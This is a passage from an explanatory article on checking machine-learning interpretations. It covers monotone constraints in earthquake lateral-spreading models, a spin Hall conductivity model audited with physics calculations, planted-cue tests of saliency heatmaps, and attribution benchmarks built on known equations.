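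| Model | Monotone constraints | Groundwater | Shaking | Distance | Flat ground | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | None | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken | 82.5% |
| Boosted trees | Groundwater, distance, shaking | Broken | Proven | Broken | Broken | 69.3% |
| Additive | None | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken | 80.1% |
| Additive | Shaking | Broken | Proven | Broken | Broken | 70.5% |
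| Additive | All four predictors | Broken | Proven | Proven | Proven | 67.2% |

In the unconstrained boosted trees, the solver found a site where increasing the shaking from 0.42 to 0.52 g lowered the predicted log odds by 0.15, which would reduce a probability of 50 per cent to about 46 per cent.

Monotone constraints made the model follow the shaking rule but not the groundwater rule, because the predicted risk can fall steadily as groundwater gets deeper and still be above 50 per cent at 5 metres. As with the mass-conserving river networks, building in one physical rule didn't ensure that the model followed the others.

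The solver looks for any counterexample to a rule, not the worst one, so a single counterexample doesn't show how badly a model breaks the rule. Kumar says the last model broke the groundwater rule "by a thin margin" because its counterexample had a predicted probability of 50.3 per cent. That site had a slope of 2.5 per cent and shaking of 0.46 g. The model's predicted risk can only rise with both, so a steeper and more strongly shaken site could have a higher probability. For the unconstrained boosted trees, Kumar reports one counterexample to the same rule at 52 per cent and another at 91 per cent.

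To measure the loss of accuracy, Kumar trained 33 variants with different numbers and depths of trees, or different numbers of pairs. Kumar scored these only on the shaking rule, by increasing the shaking at 120 sampled combinations of the other predictors.

| Model | Variants | Test accuracy | Combinations that obeyed the shaking rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, unconstrained | 12 | 74.0–84.2% | 0% |
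| Boosted trees, constrained | 12 | 68.3–70.0% | 100% |
| Additive, unconstrained | 4 | 74.6–80.1% | 3.3% |
| Additive, shaking constrained | 4 | 67.9–70.5% | 100% |
| Additive, all four constrained | 1 | 67.2% | 100% |

No variant combined accuracy above 80 per cent with full compliance, and none of the five models that Kumar checked on all four rules passed them all. Always predicting "no spreading" would be right at about 58 per cent of sites. The main boosted-tree model beat that by about 24 percentage points without constraints and by 11 with them, so the constraints removed more than half of its advantage.

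### Single predictions and the overall curve

A global interpretation showed that the boosted trees broke the shaking rule. Kumar plotted the Shapley values for shaking against its strength, and the average value fell sharply between about 0.42 and 0.52 g, where it should have risen.

Kumar argues that charts of single predictions would not reveal this because each looks reasonable by itself. In one example that violates the groundwater rule, the model gave a site with groundwater at 5.65 metres a 91 per cent chance of spreading. The Shapley values were +1.67 for distance, +0.61 for shaking, +0.52 for slope and −0.12 for groundwater. An engineer might conclude that the site was near the river, strongly shaken and steep, and accept the prediction.

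Two effects in the chart look odd, though. Distance from the river raised the predicted risk a lot, even though the site was 1.21 kilometres away. The groundwater was among the deepest in the data, yet its depth barely lowered the prediction. An engineer who had written down the expected size of both effects would have had good reason to question the chart.

Single predictions can also expose the reversed effect of shaking. Hsiao and colleagues (2024) found that shaking of 0.376 g raised the log odds by 1.29 at one site, while shaking of 0.532 g lowered them by 2.05 at another. The second value is almost conclusive evidence that the model breaks the rule that stronger shaking must never lower its prediction. The Shapley value compares the shaking at that site with the shaking at other sites, nearly all of which was weaker, so it could hardly be negative if the model obeyed the rule. At a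 site with average shaking, a negative value would be much weaker evidence. The overall plot helps an engineer find sites that reveal violations, but only the solver can prove that a model has none.

### How boosted trees obey a monotone constraint

A program builds a tree by repeatedly splitting the training sites into two groups, each time choosing the split that most reduces the error. If the predicted risk must not fall as shaking increases, the program rejects any split on shaking that would give the more strongly shaken group a lower value. Later splits on other predictors could still break this rule by changing the values within each group, so the program also has to limit those values.

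*A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020) describes how LightGBM, a popular program for boosted trees, enforced these constraints at the time. Suppose a split gives the weakly shaken group a value of 0.3 and the strongly shaken group 0.6. The midpoint, 0.45, becomes the maximum for later values in the first group and the minimum for later values in the second. Every tree then satisfies the constraint, and so does their sum.

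These limits can be stricter than necessary. In an example from Auguste and colleagues, LightGBM's limit gives some points a value of 0.45, although their true value of 0.7 would also satisfy the constraint. XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints*, the documentation for the program Kumar used, warns that constraints can also rule out every available split and leave the trees too shallow. The software might explain some of the lost accuracy, but probably not much. When Auguste and colleagues tried less restrictive methods on census data, the model's error fell by about 1 per cent at most. Kumar's additive models, fitted with different software, also lost nearly 10 percentage points of accuracy when only shaking was constrained.

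Constraining one predictor may also have less effect than it seems to. In InterpretML's *Monotone models*, an online discussion, the developers of a program for additive models warn that a model can get around the constraint by using correlated predictors. If the data contain two copies of a predictor and an analyst constrains only one, the model can use the other to undo the constraint. The developers usually recommend editing the model's curves after training instead, except where a relationship is known to be monotone, as in some physical systems.

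Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, redrew an additive model's curves for groundwater, distance and shaking so that each went only in the expected direction. They also replaced the least plausible parts of the joint effects between these predictors. Accuracy fell from 80 to 75 per cent, a smaller loss than in Kumar's constrained models. But they left the joint effect of elevation and shaking unchanged, although it had been the most influential term in the original model, so the predicted risk could still fall with stronger shaking at some elevations.

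### What the lost accuracy means

*What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev 2025), which compares models that predict loan defaults, measures the relative change in performance when an analyst adds monotonicity constraints. By this measure, accuracy fell by 16 per cent in Kumar's main boosted-tree model. Whether that is a real loss depends on why the unconstrained model was more accurate.

The rule may be too strict for the predictors available. Any given piece of ground is more likely to spread if it shakes harder, but the model compares different pieces of ground without soil data. Suppose that loose sand spreads at 50 per cent of sites with shaking of 0.45 g and 70 per cent of sites with 0.52 g, while clay spreads at 5 and 10 per cent. If 90 per cent of the sites at 0.45 g are sand but only 10 per cent of those at 0.52 g are, the overall rate falls from 45.5 to 16 per cent as shaking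 increases. The rule holds for each soil, but the most accurate model without soil data would break it.

The original additive model of Hsiao and colleagues may have been right for the wrong reason at a site 90 metres from the river, which did not spread despite shaking of 0.52 g. The model predicted this correctly only because its term for the joint effect of distance and shaking lowered the log odds of spreading by 3.7. After editing, the same term raised them by 3.2, and the model wrongly predicted spreading. The researchers suspect that a factor missing from the model, such as soil type, protected the site.

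However, an earlier study by Hsiao and colleagues gives some evidence that soil isn't the whole explanation. When they added four measures of soil strength and type to their boosted trees in 2024, the reversed effect of shaking remained and accuracy fell slightly, from 84.2 to 82.8 per cent. These measures covered only the first 4 metres below the water table, so deeper soil could still matter. The researchers also noted that many of the strongly shaken sites that didn't spread were on higher ground and further from the river.

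Noisy data may be another cause. The 2024 study examined a cluster of sites more than 3 metres above sea level with shaking between 0.43 and 0.47 g. According to the satellite images, 77 per cent of them had spread, but ground surveys recorded only minor liquefaction and no apparent sideways movement. If the surveys are right, a model that predicts a peak in risk at this level of shaking gains accuracy by reproducing errors in the data. Held-out sites from the same area contain the same errors, so reproducing them also raises the model's test score.

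The lost accuracy could also be spurious because all the data come from one earthquake, in which the strength of shaking depended largely on location. A flexible model could use shaking to identify parts of the city where the ground had spread, much as the X-ray model identified hospitals. This would improve its predictions for neighbouring test sites but could mislead engineers in the next earthquake.

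Kumar's results show that the constraints reduce accuracy for these two kinds of model, with these four predictors, in this earthquake. They can't show which explanation is right, because every accuracy figure comes from the same event. The 2024 study supports both noisy data and confounding (differences between sites that happen to correlate with the strength of shaking) as explanations, but doesn't show how much of the loss each accounts for. Testing the models with and without the constraints on another earthquake would help. If the constrained model did better there, much of the accuracy it lost in Christchurch was probably spurious.

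## A materials model checked against physics calculations

Some materials scientists can use the laws of physics to calculate the quantity their models predict. This makes their models easier to check than the Christchurch models, because engineers can't rerun the earthquake with stronger shaking. If an interpretation suggests that a materials model is wrong about a compound, scientists can calculate the answer for that compound and compare. Mahshook and Banerjee (2026) did this for a property called spin Hall conductivity in *Auditing Machine-Learning Models and Their Training Data with Explainability and First-Principles Verification*.

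### Spin Hall conductivity

Every electron has a spin, which makes it behave like a tiny magnet. When an electric current flows through a metal such as platinum or tungsten, electrons with opposite spins drift towards opposite sides. This sideways flow of spin is the spin Hall effect, and the spin Hall conductivity is its size for a given electric field:

spin current = spin Hall conductivity × electric field

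A crystal has 27 spin Hall conductivities (3 × 3 × 3) because the flow, the field and the spin can each point in three directions (IFW Dresden, *Database of calculated Spin Hall conductivities (SHC)*). The models predict the largest of them, in units of (ħ/e)(S/cm).

A strong spin current can switch a magnet, so materials with high conductivities could make computer memory faster and reduce its power use, according to Osaka University's *New research fuels the future of data storage* (2025). Platinum works well but is expensive, and researchers are still looking for cheaper materials. Max Planck Institute of Microstructure Physics' *Giant intrinsic spin Hall effect in W3Ta and other A15 superconductors* notes that there is no simple method for finding them.

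High conductivities are rare. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Spin-orbitronic materials with record spin-charge conversion from high-throughput ab initio calculations*, calculated the conductivity of over 20,000 crystals and found only 169 above 1,000 and only 11 comparable to platinum or better. One calculation takes about 1,000 core-hours, or six weeks on a single processor core. Researchers therefore train models on the compounds they have already calculated and use the models to choose which compounds to calculate next.

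### A model that uses only the chemical formula

Mahshook and Banerjee started with 9,249 calculated values from *Accelerating spin Hall conductivity predictions via machine learning* (Zhao, Lai and colleagues, 2024). The same formula can form different crystals, as carbon forms diamond and graphite, and a model that uses only formulas can't distinguish them. If one form were in the training data and another in the test data, the test would be too easy. Mahshook and Banerjee therefore kept only the most stable form of each compound and dropped compounds for which they couldn't identify it. This left 7,513 compounds, and they held out 1,503 of these for testing.

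The model is a random forest with 211 predictors. Of these, 118 give the share of each chemical element in the compound. Most of the others describe the atoms' outer electrons, including the fractions in s, p, d and f orbitals, which are differently shaped regions around an atom. These predictors make physical sense because the spin Hall effect depends on spin–orbit coupling, the link between an electron's spin and its motion, which is much stronger in heavy elements. The effect also depends on how different orbitals mix in the crystal.

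More than half of the conductivities are below 200, but a few exceed 2,000. To stop the many low values from dominating the fit, Mahshook and Banerjee trained the model on a transformed conductivity:

transformed value = (y^λ − 1)/λ

Here y is the conductivity, and the software sets λ to make the distribution roughly bell-shaped. If λ were 0.25, for example, conductivities of 200 and 2,000 would become about 11 and 23.

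The forest's average error on the test compounds was 114.5 in the original units. Mahshook and Banerjee quote 118.7 for Zhao and colleagues' neural network, which also uses the crystal structure, but Zhao and colleagues give 115.4 in their abstract. The forest also averaged 115.4 over eight random splits of the data, so the two models seem about equally accurate, although their different test sets limit the comparison. This error is large relative to a typical compound's conductivity, so the forest is more useful for ranking candidates than for estimating their conductivities.

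Leaving out the structure loses information about conductivity. Where the data contained several crystals with the same formula, their conductivities had an average standard deviation of about 259, more than twice the model's average error. Zhang and colleagues also found that the crystals with the highest conductivities tend to have more planes of mirror symmetry, which can't be determined from a formula.

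### Which predictors the model relies on

Averaged over the whole dataset, the Shapley values ranked the outer-electron predictors highly, along with heavy elements such as platinum, bismuth, tantalum and osmium. The high ranking of heavy elements makes physical sense. Platinum, iridium, hafnium and tantalum were the most common elements among the compounds that Zhang and colleagues found to have conductivities above 500. *Active Learning Guided Computational Discovery of 2D Materials* (2025) had also applied Shapley values to a spin Hall conductivity model, trained on only 41 compounds, and linked its influential predictors to heavy elements.

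The p-electron fraction, the share of a compound's outer electrons in p orbitals, is harder to judge. It stayed near the top of the ranking in all 20 refits on random resamples of the training data, so its importance isn't due to chance in one sample. But a spurious cue can be just as stable, and Mahshook and Banerjee acknowledge that Shapley values don't identify causes.

Writing down the expected effect beforehand would have helped. Mahshook and Banerjee explain what the p-electron fraction is supposed to represent, but not whether a higher fraction should raise or lower the prediction, or by how much. Both high and low fractions raised some predictions and lowered others. They attribute this to complicated interactions between orbitals, which is plausible, but that explanation would have fitted almost any pattern.

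### Platinum and the p-electron fraction

The explanations of single predictions showed a more specific problem. The p-electron fraction raised the prediction a lot in compounds with platinum but less in compounds with other heavy elements, although their spin–orbit coupling was comparable. Mahshook and Banerjee also examined three training compounds whose conductivity the model underestimated by more than 900. All three contained heavy elements but no platinum, and the p-electron predictors accounted for most of the shortfall.

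They conclude that the forest learned to use the p-electron fraction partly as a marker for platinum, because platinum dominates the high-conductivity compounds in the data. As with temperature and daylight in the heating example, the model can attribute the effect of one predictor to the other. Platinum has no outer p electrons, but neither do iridium and osmium, so a low fraction doesn't guarantee that a compound contains platinum.

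To separate the two, Mahshook and Banerjee randomly shuffled the p-electron fraction among the compounds that contain platinum. The slope of the partial dependence curve for compounds with heavy elements fell from 3.7 to 0.53 in transformed units, so about 86 per cent of the apparent effect disappeared.

This is decent evidence that the p-electron fraction has little effect of its own in the model, but there are two difficulties. The first is that partial dependence overwrites every compound's p-electron fraction, so shuffling the recorded values can't change the curve unless the model also changes. The fall must come from a further step that the paper's main text doesn't describe, such as refitting the forest to the shuffled data.

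The other difficulty is that p electrons may really matter more in compounds with platinum. Shuffling would destroy that relationship along with any spurious one, so the curve would flatten in either case. To find out whether the relationship is real, researchers could calculate the conductivities of compounds with the same share of platinum but different p-electron fractions.

Mahshook and Banerjee found the same pattern in a Gaussian process, a kind of model that fits a smooth function and estimates its own uncertainty. Because a Gaussian process works very differently from a forest, they conclude that the problem lies in the data and the predictors, and that switching to another kind of model won't fix it. That is reasonable for models with these 211 predictors, but they didn't test whether a network that also uses the crystal structure would have the same fault.

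### Whether the association harms screening

A model used for screening only has to rank the best compounds near the top, so it can underestimate their conductivity and still be useful. Mahshook and Banerjee tested the model's ranking on the 1,503 held-out compounds, 25 of which had conductivities of at least 1,000. They ranked the compounds by predicted conductivity and counted how many of the 25 appeared near the top. Then they applied a correction factor to the predictions for compounds with a heavy element but no platinum, and ranked all the compounds again. If the model had been ranking such compounds too low, the correction should have moved more of the 25 up the list.

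| High-conductivity compounds found (of 25) | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 | Top 150 | Top 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 6 | 9 | 15 | 17 | 20 |
| Factor of 1.2 | 6 | 9 | 15 | 19 | 21 |
| Factor of 1.6 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 19 | 21 |

The correction found at most two more compounds, and only when the researchers ran calculations on 150 or more. When they lowered the threshold for high conductivity to 500, the correction made the results worse for every list of 100 or more compounds. At thresholds of 1,500 and 2,000, the uncorrected ranking already found nearly all of the few compounds that qualified.

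KBa₂Re has a conductivity of 1,343, but the model predicted 433. A correction factor of 1.4 moved it into the top 100 but pushed out another high-conductivity compound. The correction also raises the ranking of many platinum-free compounds with low conductivities. Mahshook and Banerjee don't recommend using it, partly because they tried several factors and judged them on the same test set. They would prefer training data with a wider variety of platinum-free compounds.

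The learned association therefore does only slight harm on this test set, but it could matter more in wider use. The team also applied the model to about 40,000 formulas from a public database, and 87 per cent of those with a heavy element contained no platinum.

### Calculating the answer

A first-principles calculation starts from the atoms in the crystal and the equations of quantum mechanics. Nobody fits it to known spin Hall conductivities, so it doesn't depend on the model or on any interpretation of the model. Mahshook and Banerjee's calculation has four steps:

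1. Adjust the positions of the atoms until the forces on them almost vanish.
2. Calculate the energies that electrons can have in the crystal, including spin–orbit coupling.
3. Build a compact description of these energies that a computer can evaluate quickly.
4. Add up the contributions to the conductivity at 8 million points, which represent different ways for electrons to move through the crystal.

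Each contribution contains the factor 1/(Eₙ − Eₘ)², where Eₙ and Eₘ are two of the energies available to an electron. If everything else stays the same, halving the gap between them quadruples the contribution. A few places where energies nearly meet can therefore account for most of a crystal's conductivity. Zhang and colleagues traced high conductivities to such places, which mirror symmetry often produces.

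Mahshook and Banerjee calculated the conductivity of six compounds. They reported both the highest value at any electron energy they examined and the highest within 0.5 electronvolts of the Fermi level, the energy up to which electrons fill the available states. The second value is more relevant to a device at room temperature.

| Compound | Contains platinum | Model's prediction | Calculated peak | Calculated near the Fermi level |
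|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPt₈ | Yes | 1,452 | 1,393 | 1,393 |
| BiPt | Yes | 814 | 1,229 | 883 |
| LiIr | No | 1,141 | 1,826 | 1,826 |
| HgOsPb₂ | No | 717 | 2,703 | 2,703 |
| HfC | No | 695 | 120 | 120 |
| K₂Pb₂O₃ | No | 11 | 85 | 2.5 |

The paper's main evidence that the model underestimates platinum-free compounds is HgOsPb₂, whose calculated conductivity is 3.8 times the prediction. The calculation leaves little doubt that the model is wrong about this compound, but it is weaker evidence of why. The model had no information about crystal structure, which could explain the error without any confusion between platinum and p electrons.

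HgOsPb₂ and LiIr were on the 2019 list of 11 materials comparable to platinum or better, so researchers already had good reason to expect high values. A model's uncertain predictions tend to be close to typical values, so they will be too low for most compounds picked for their exceptional conductivity, whether or not those compounds contain platinum.

The contrast with platinum compounds is less clear than the paper suggests. Mahshook and Banerjee count BiPt as a success because the prediction is within 8 per cent of the value near the Fermi level. However, they say the peak is the right comparison for the model, and BiPt's peak is 51 per cent above the prediction. LiIr's peak is 60 per cent above the prediction, and they count that as an underestimate. In their comparison with published values, the model predicted a conductivity of 132 for the platinum compound V₃Pt, while the reported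 value is 440.

A fairer test would be to randomly select compounds with and without platinum that have similar predictions, then calculate their conductivities. If the diagnosis is right, the platinum-free compounds should have higher calculated values on average.

### An error in the training data

The calculations can also test the data. HfC had a conductivity of 3.62 in the training data, but the model predicted 695. The calculated value was 120, which suggests that both were wrong. The prediction was nearly six times too high, probably because hafnium is a heavy element, and the recorded value was about 33 times too low. As with the doubtful satellite readings from Christchurch, a model could score well on a held-out test by reproducing such errors.

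Mahshook and Banerjee call this a "probable" error, and the caution is sensible. The public search page of IFW Dresden's database lists the conductivity at the Fermi level separately from the maximum within 0.5 electronvolts of it. If the recorded value for HfC is the conductivity exactly at the Fermi level, it might be correct but measure something else. The choice of measure can make this much difference, since the calculated peak for K₂Pb₂O₃ is 34 times the value near the Fermi level. Reporting HfC's calculated conductivity exactly at the Fermi level would help settle whether the recorded value is wrong.

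Independent calculations can disagree, too. The value for the compound W₃Ta is 1,011 in the training data but 2,250 in a specialised study. The model predicted 770, which is lower than both, but the size of its error depends on which calculation is right. Mahshook and Banerjee didn't calculate this compound themselves.

### What the check costs and where it is unavailable

At 1,000 core-hours each, the six calculations would take about 6,000 core-hours, or two and a half days on a machine with 100 cores. Calculating all 40,000 screened formulas would take 40 million core-hours. Researchers can use the interpretations to choose which few compounds to calculate, but they still need a random sample to estimate how often the model or the data are wrong.

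The calculation checks the quantity that the model predicts, but an engineer would measure something slightly different. It covers only the part of the spin Hall effect that would occur in a perfect crystal, not the part caused by electrons scattering, which is much harder to calculate. Zhang and colleagues say that different experiments often give very different conductivities because nobody can measure a spin current directly. The definition of a spin current is also ambiguous. To avoid these problems, a program described by Osaka University calculates how much spin builds up at a material's edges, which experimenters can measure.

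Most fields have no comparable check. Doctors can't calculate from physics whether a pneumonia patient would survive at home. Hydrologists can compare a network with a process-based model, but they adjust that model's parameters to match measured flows.

Many materials models lack one as well, because their targets are measurements collected from published papers. The laboratory that made a material can then be a spurious cue. Jablonka (2026), in *Clever Materials*, tested this on five datasets. He trained models to predict each paper's authors, journal and year from the chemistry of the material, then used only those predictions to estimate the material's properties. If this works as well as the usual method, the usual method's accuracy doesn't prove that it has learned any chemistry.

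The indirect method was right 90.0 per cent of the time when identifying the most efficient 10 per cent of solar cells made from perovskite crystals, and the usual method was right 89.9 per cent of the time. Always answering "no" would also be right about 90 per cent of the time, which makes this result less striking. Jablonka acknowledges that the effect depends on how he measures performance. For the colour of light-emitting molecules, the indirect method did better than always guessing the average but worse than the usual method. For battery capacity, it did no better than guessing the average.

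Even a strong result wouldn't prove that the usual model relies on the laboratory, because the predicted authors are calculated from the chemistry and may carry real chemical information. Jablonka recommends holding out whole research groups or later years for testing, instead of random materials. A model that had mainly learned which laboratories make good solar cells should do noticeably worse on that test.

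## Testing the diagnostics where the answer is known

Mahshook and Banerjee's calculations showed that their model was wrong about particular compounds, but they did not show whether the interpretations had described its reasons correctly. To test a diagnostic, researchers need a model whose reasons they already know. They can plant a cue and train a model to rely on it, or generate the data from equations, and then check whether the diagnostic finds what they put in.

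### Heatmaps of untrained networks

Early tests concerned heatmaps, which score each pixel of an image by its influence on a network's prediction. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, argues that, at minimum, a heatmap should change when the network does. For example, the gradient of a linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ consists of the two weights, so changing the weights changes a heatmap based on the gradient. The team replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, either all at once or layer by layer, and compared the heatmaps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which had no real relation to the images.

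For most methods, the heatmap of a handwritten zero looked much the same whether the network had learned from real or random labels. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed both tests. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation, a popular method, among those that failed. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images. Guided backpropagation passed when each image contained two objects and only one of them determined the label.

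A diagnostic can pass these tests and still be useless for finding a wrong reason. For example, conditional Shapley values can't distinguish model A from model B, but they would pass because giving a heating model random weights changes its predictions and therefore the values.

### Planting a cue

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran a more relevant test in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they added one of three cues to every image of one class: a hospital's tag, a pattern of stripes or a slight blur of the background. For example, they put the tag on every X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty.

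They used a perturbation test to confirm that a network had learned the cue. They took images the network had assigned to other classes, added the cue, and counted how many it then assigned to the cue's class. They called a network faulty if this proportion was above 85 per cent, and sound if it was below 10 per cent for every cue.

They then compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlighted only the cue, using a visual similarity index on which identical images score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. The table gives the average similarity for images that contain the tag.

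| Heatmap method | Hands, faulty network | Hands, sound network | Dogs, faulty network | Dogs, sound network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag whether or not the network relied on it. For the dog photographs, the two cases scored almost the same, and the plain gradient resembled the ideal map slightly more for the network that did not rely on the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a network relies on it. None of the four methods reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew it was there.

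The team also tested TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user chooses. It detected the tag and the stripes when the user asked about them, with fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, but it also missed the blur. When the user asked only about medical concepts, the results for faulty and sound networks didn't differ significantly. Another method, influence functions, ranks the training images by their effect on a prediction. For a faulty network, more of the top images contained the cue, but a user would have to know the cue to choose a suitable test image and notice the pattern.

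### Whether people notice

A user can't normally compare a suspect network with a sound one, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told only some of them that the model might rely on spurious cues. These are the median ratings:

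| Explanation shown | Sound model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Faulty model, not warned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants who had not been warned were less enthusiastic about the faulty model when they saw an explanation, but they didn't reject it, whatever the explanation method. Even among those who had been warned, only the TCAV group gave it a median rating below the midpoint of the scale.

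*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) disputes how much these experiments prove, because the similarity scores are hard to interpret. In the paper's own simple task, pure-noise heatmaps scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on the measures that Adebayo and colleagues used, almost the same as ideal heatmaps.

Their alternative replaces the human user with a second model. They trained 100 networks that relied on a planted cue and 100 that did not, then trained a classifier to use the networks' explanations to tell the two groups apart. On networks it had not seen, the classifier was right 72 to 83 per cent of the time with heatmaps from one set of simple shapes, and at least 98 per cent with another. On the second set, it did nearly as well with images that neither contained the cue nor belonged to the class associated with it, even though a person could see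 nothing suspicious in those heatmaps.

So the explanations contain more information about the cue than people can see. However, the classifier was trained on 140 networks already labelled as faulty or sound, and the faulty ones all had the same cue. An analyst who doesn't know the cue has no such examples, so the result doesn't give them a way to find it.

### What a list of expectations can cover

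Writing down expectations in advance helps most when the analyst names a specific cue the model might wrongly rely on. If the analyst expects a hospital tag to have no effect, for example, they can add the tag to some images and see whether the predictions change. Adebayo and colleagues used this test, without heatmaps, to confirm that their models relied on the cues they had planted. To confirm a suspected cue with heatmaps, they recommend choosing images that contain the cue and generating the heatmaps for the class associated with it.

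A list of expectations can catch some models that use a cue nobody thought of, but it can miss others. An engineer who expects demand to fall by 3 to 5 units per degree will reject model B because it doesn't respond to temperature, even if the engineer never suspects that it uses daylight. But a skin-lesion classifier that used both the lesion and the surgeon's ink could meet every expectation about lesions.

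Researchers do sometimes find cues they hadn't suspected, such as the agar in the plant-disease images. But the agar was plainly visible, and the network's high accuracy had already made the researchers suspicious.

The gap should be smaller for tables than for images, because an analyst can write an expectation for every column, including those that should have no effect. But a column can still contain a cue that its name doesn't reveal. A heart rate of zero in the pneumonia data could mean that nobody had measured it, and the p-electron fraction partly served as a marker for platinum. It therefore makes sense to list what the data describe and how they were produced, including the hospital, instrument, year and place, and to check whether the predictors reveal any of these production details. Adebayo and colleagues tested only image models and say it is unclear whether their findings extend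 to other data, such as time series.

### Benchmarks with known contributions

In climate science, the usual way to judge an interpretation is to ask whether it looks right to an expert. Mamalakis and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, proposed a more objective test, using an artificial target that is a sum of separate functions of the inputs:

y = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + Cₚ(xₚ)

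The true contribution of input j is Cⱼ(xⱼ), however complicated each function is. The researchers could therefore train a network on the artificial data and score each method against the true contributions.

Gradient methods may give a good estimate of sensitivity, but a sensitivity is different from a contribution. In heating model A, the sensitivity to temperature is −4 units per degree on every day. Compared with the average day of 5 degrees, temperature contributes −20 units on a 10-degree day and zero on a 5-degree day. We need the sensitivity to check an expectation about the slope, and the contribution to check an expectation about why demand is low on a particular day.

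A follow-up, *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), used images in which circular frames counted towards one class and square frames against it, to test whether methods get the sign right. A network only approximates the rule that generated its data, so some of the mismatch in such tests comes from the network rather than the method.

### A chaotic system with known equations

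Real weather isn't a sum of separate effects. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, therefore used the Lorenz-63 system, a very simplified description of convection in a fluid:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The three variables trace a path around two lobes shaped like a butterfly's wings. Near the centre, a tiny change in x or y can send the path into the other lobe. The team trained a network to predict the three values 0.25 time units ahead, and its predictions explained 99.99 per cent of the variation in the test data.

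Because the equations are known, the researchers could calculate how a tiny change in each variable now would alter each variable later. This gave nine true sensitivities at every point, without using the network. From these they also calculated reference contributions, so that they could compare each of seven methods with a reference that answers the same question:

| Question | Methods | Reference from the equations |
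|---|---|---|
| How much would a small change in this input alter the forecast? | Gradient | Sensitivity |
| How much does this input contribute, with the comparison built into the method? | Input × gradient, three versions of layer-wise relevance propagation | Sensitivity × current value |
| How much does it contribute compared with a baseline the user chooses? | Integrated gradients, Shapley values | Sensitivity added up along a path from the baseline |

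The gradient came closest to the true sensitivities, and the other groups also scored best against their own references. With one exception, the sizes of the effects correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference, but only at 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one. The exception was a version of relevance propagation that discards negative contributions. It can help show what supports a classification, but it is poorly suited to forecasts because the inputs that lower a forecast also matter.

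The signs were less sensitive to the choice of method. They agreed with the matching reference 90 to 100 per cent of the time and with a mismatched one 65 to 76 per cent of the time. So an analyst who tests only the direction of an effect might not notice that they chose a method for a different question.

The network's explanations agreed least with the references inside the lobes, where its forecasts were best. Higgs and colleagues explain that errors grow slowly there, so a network can forecast well with the wrong sensitivities. Near the centre, where errors grow quickly, it must get at least the strongest effects right. For the plain gradient, a mismatch must come from the network, because software can calculate that gradient exactly.

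However, the link between forecast error and position was fairly weak, with a rank correlation of 0.23. Part of the pattern may also come from how agreement was measured. An explanation can score well by getting one effect right if that effect is much larger than the rest, as it is near the centre.

Weather forecasters can run a similar check on full-sized models, because some conventional weather models come with a program that calculates their sensitivities. Higgs and colleagues describe two such comparisons. In the first, an AI model and a conventional model both attributed the strengthening of Storm Xynthia mainly to the same narrow band of moisture. In the second, the AI model GraphCast overestimated the effect of moisture by a factor of about ten. Conventional models are also approximate, so their sensitivities are a reference point rather than the true values.

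### The choice of baseline

A contribution is always measured by comparing the prediction with some other case, and the choice of that case can change the contribution's sign. In model A, temperature's contribution of −20 units on a 10-degree day becomes +40 if the comparison is with a 20-degree day, and both figures are correct.

The baseline can also hide an important input. In the Lorenz system, x and y have the strongest influence near the centre, where both are close to zero. Methods that multiply the gradient by the input's value use zero as the baseline, so they assign x and y almost no contribution there. Someone who expected x and y to matter most near the centre might then wrongly reject the network.

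Higgs and colleagues also describe an experiment from 2023 in which Mamalakis and colleagues trained a network to estimate the global average temperature from a map of yearly temperatures. Compared with a baseline of 0 °C, the tropics and subtropics contributed most to the estimate. Compared with the climate of 1850–1880, land and mid-latitude oceans stood out, because the contributions now explained why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period. An analyst should therefore state the baseline as part of the expected result before looking at any contributions.

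### Rebuilding the predictions

Artificial data allow exact answers but may not resemble an analyst's data. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, propose a test that also works on real data. They argue that if an explanation describes how a model uses its predictors, it should be possible to rebuild the model's predictions from that explanation.

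For partial dependence and ALE, they read the effect of each predictor from its curve and add the effects up:

rebuilt prediction = constant + c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + … + cₚ(xₚ)

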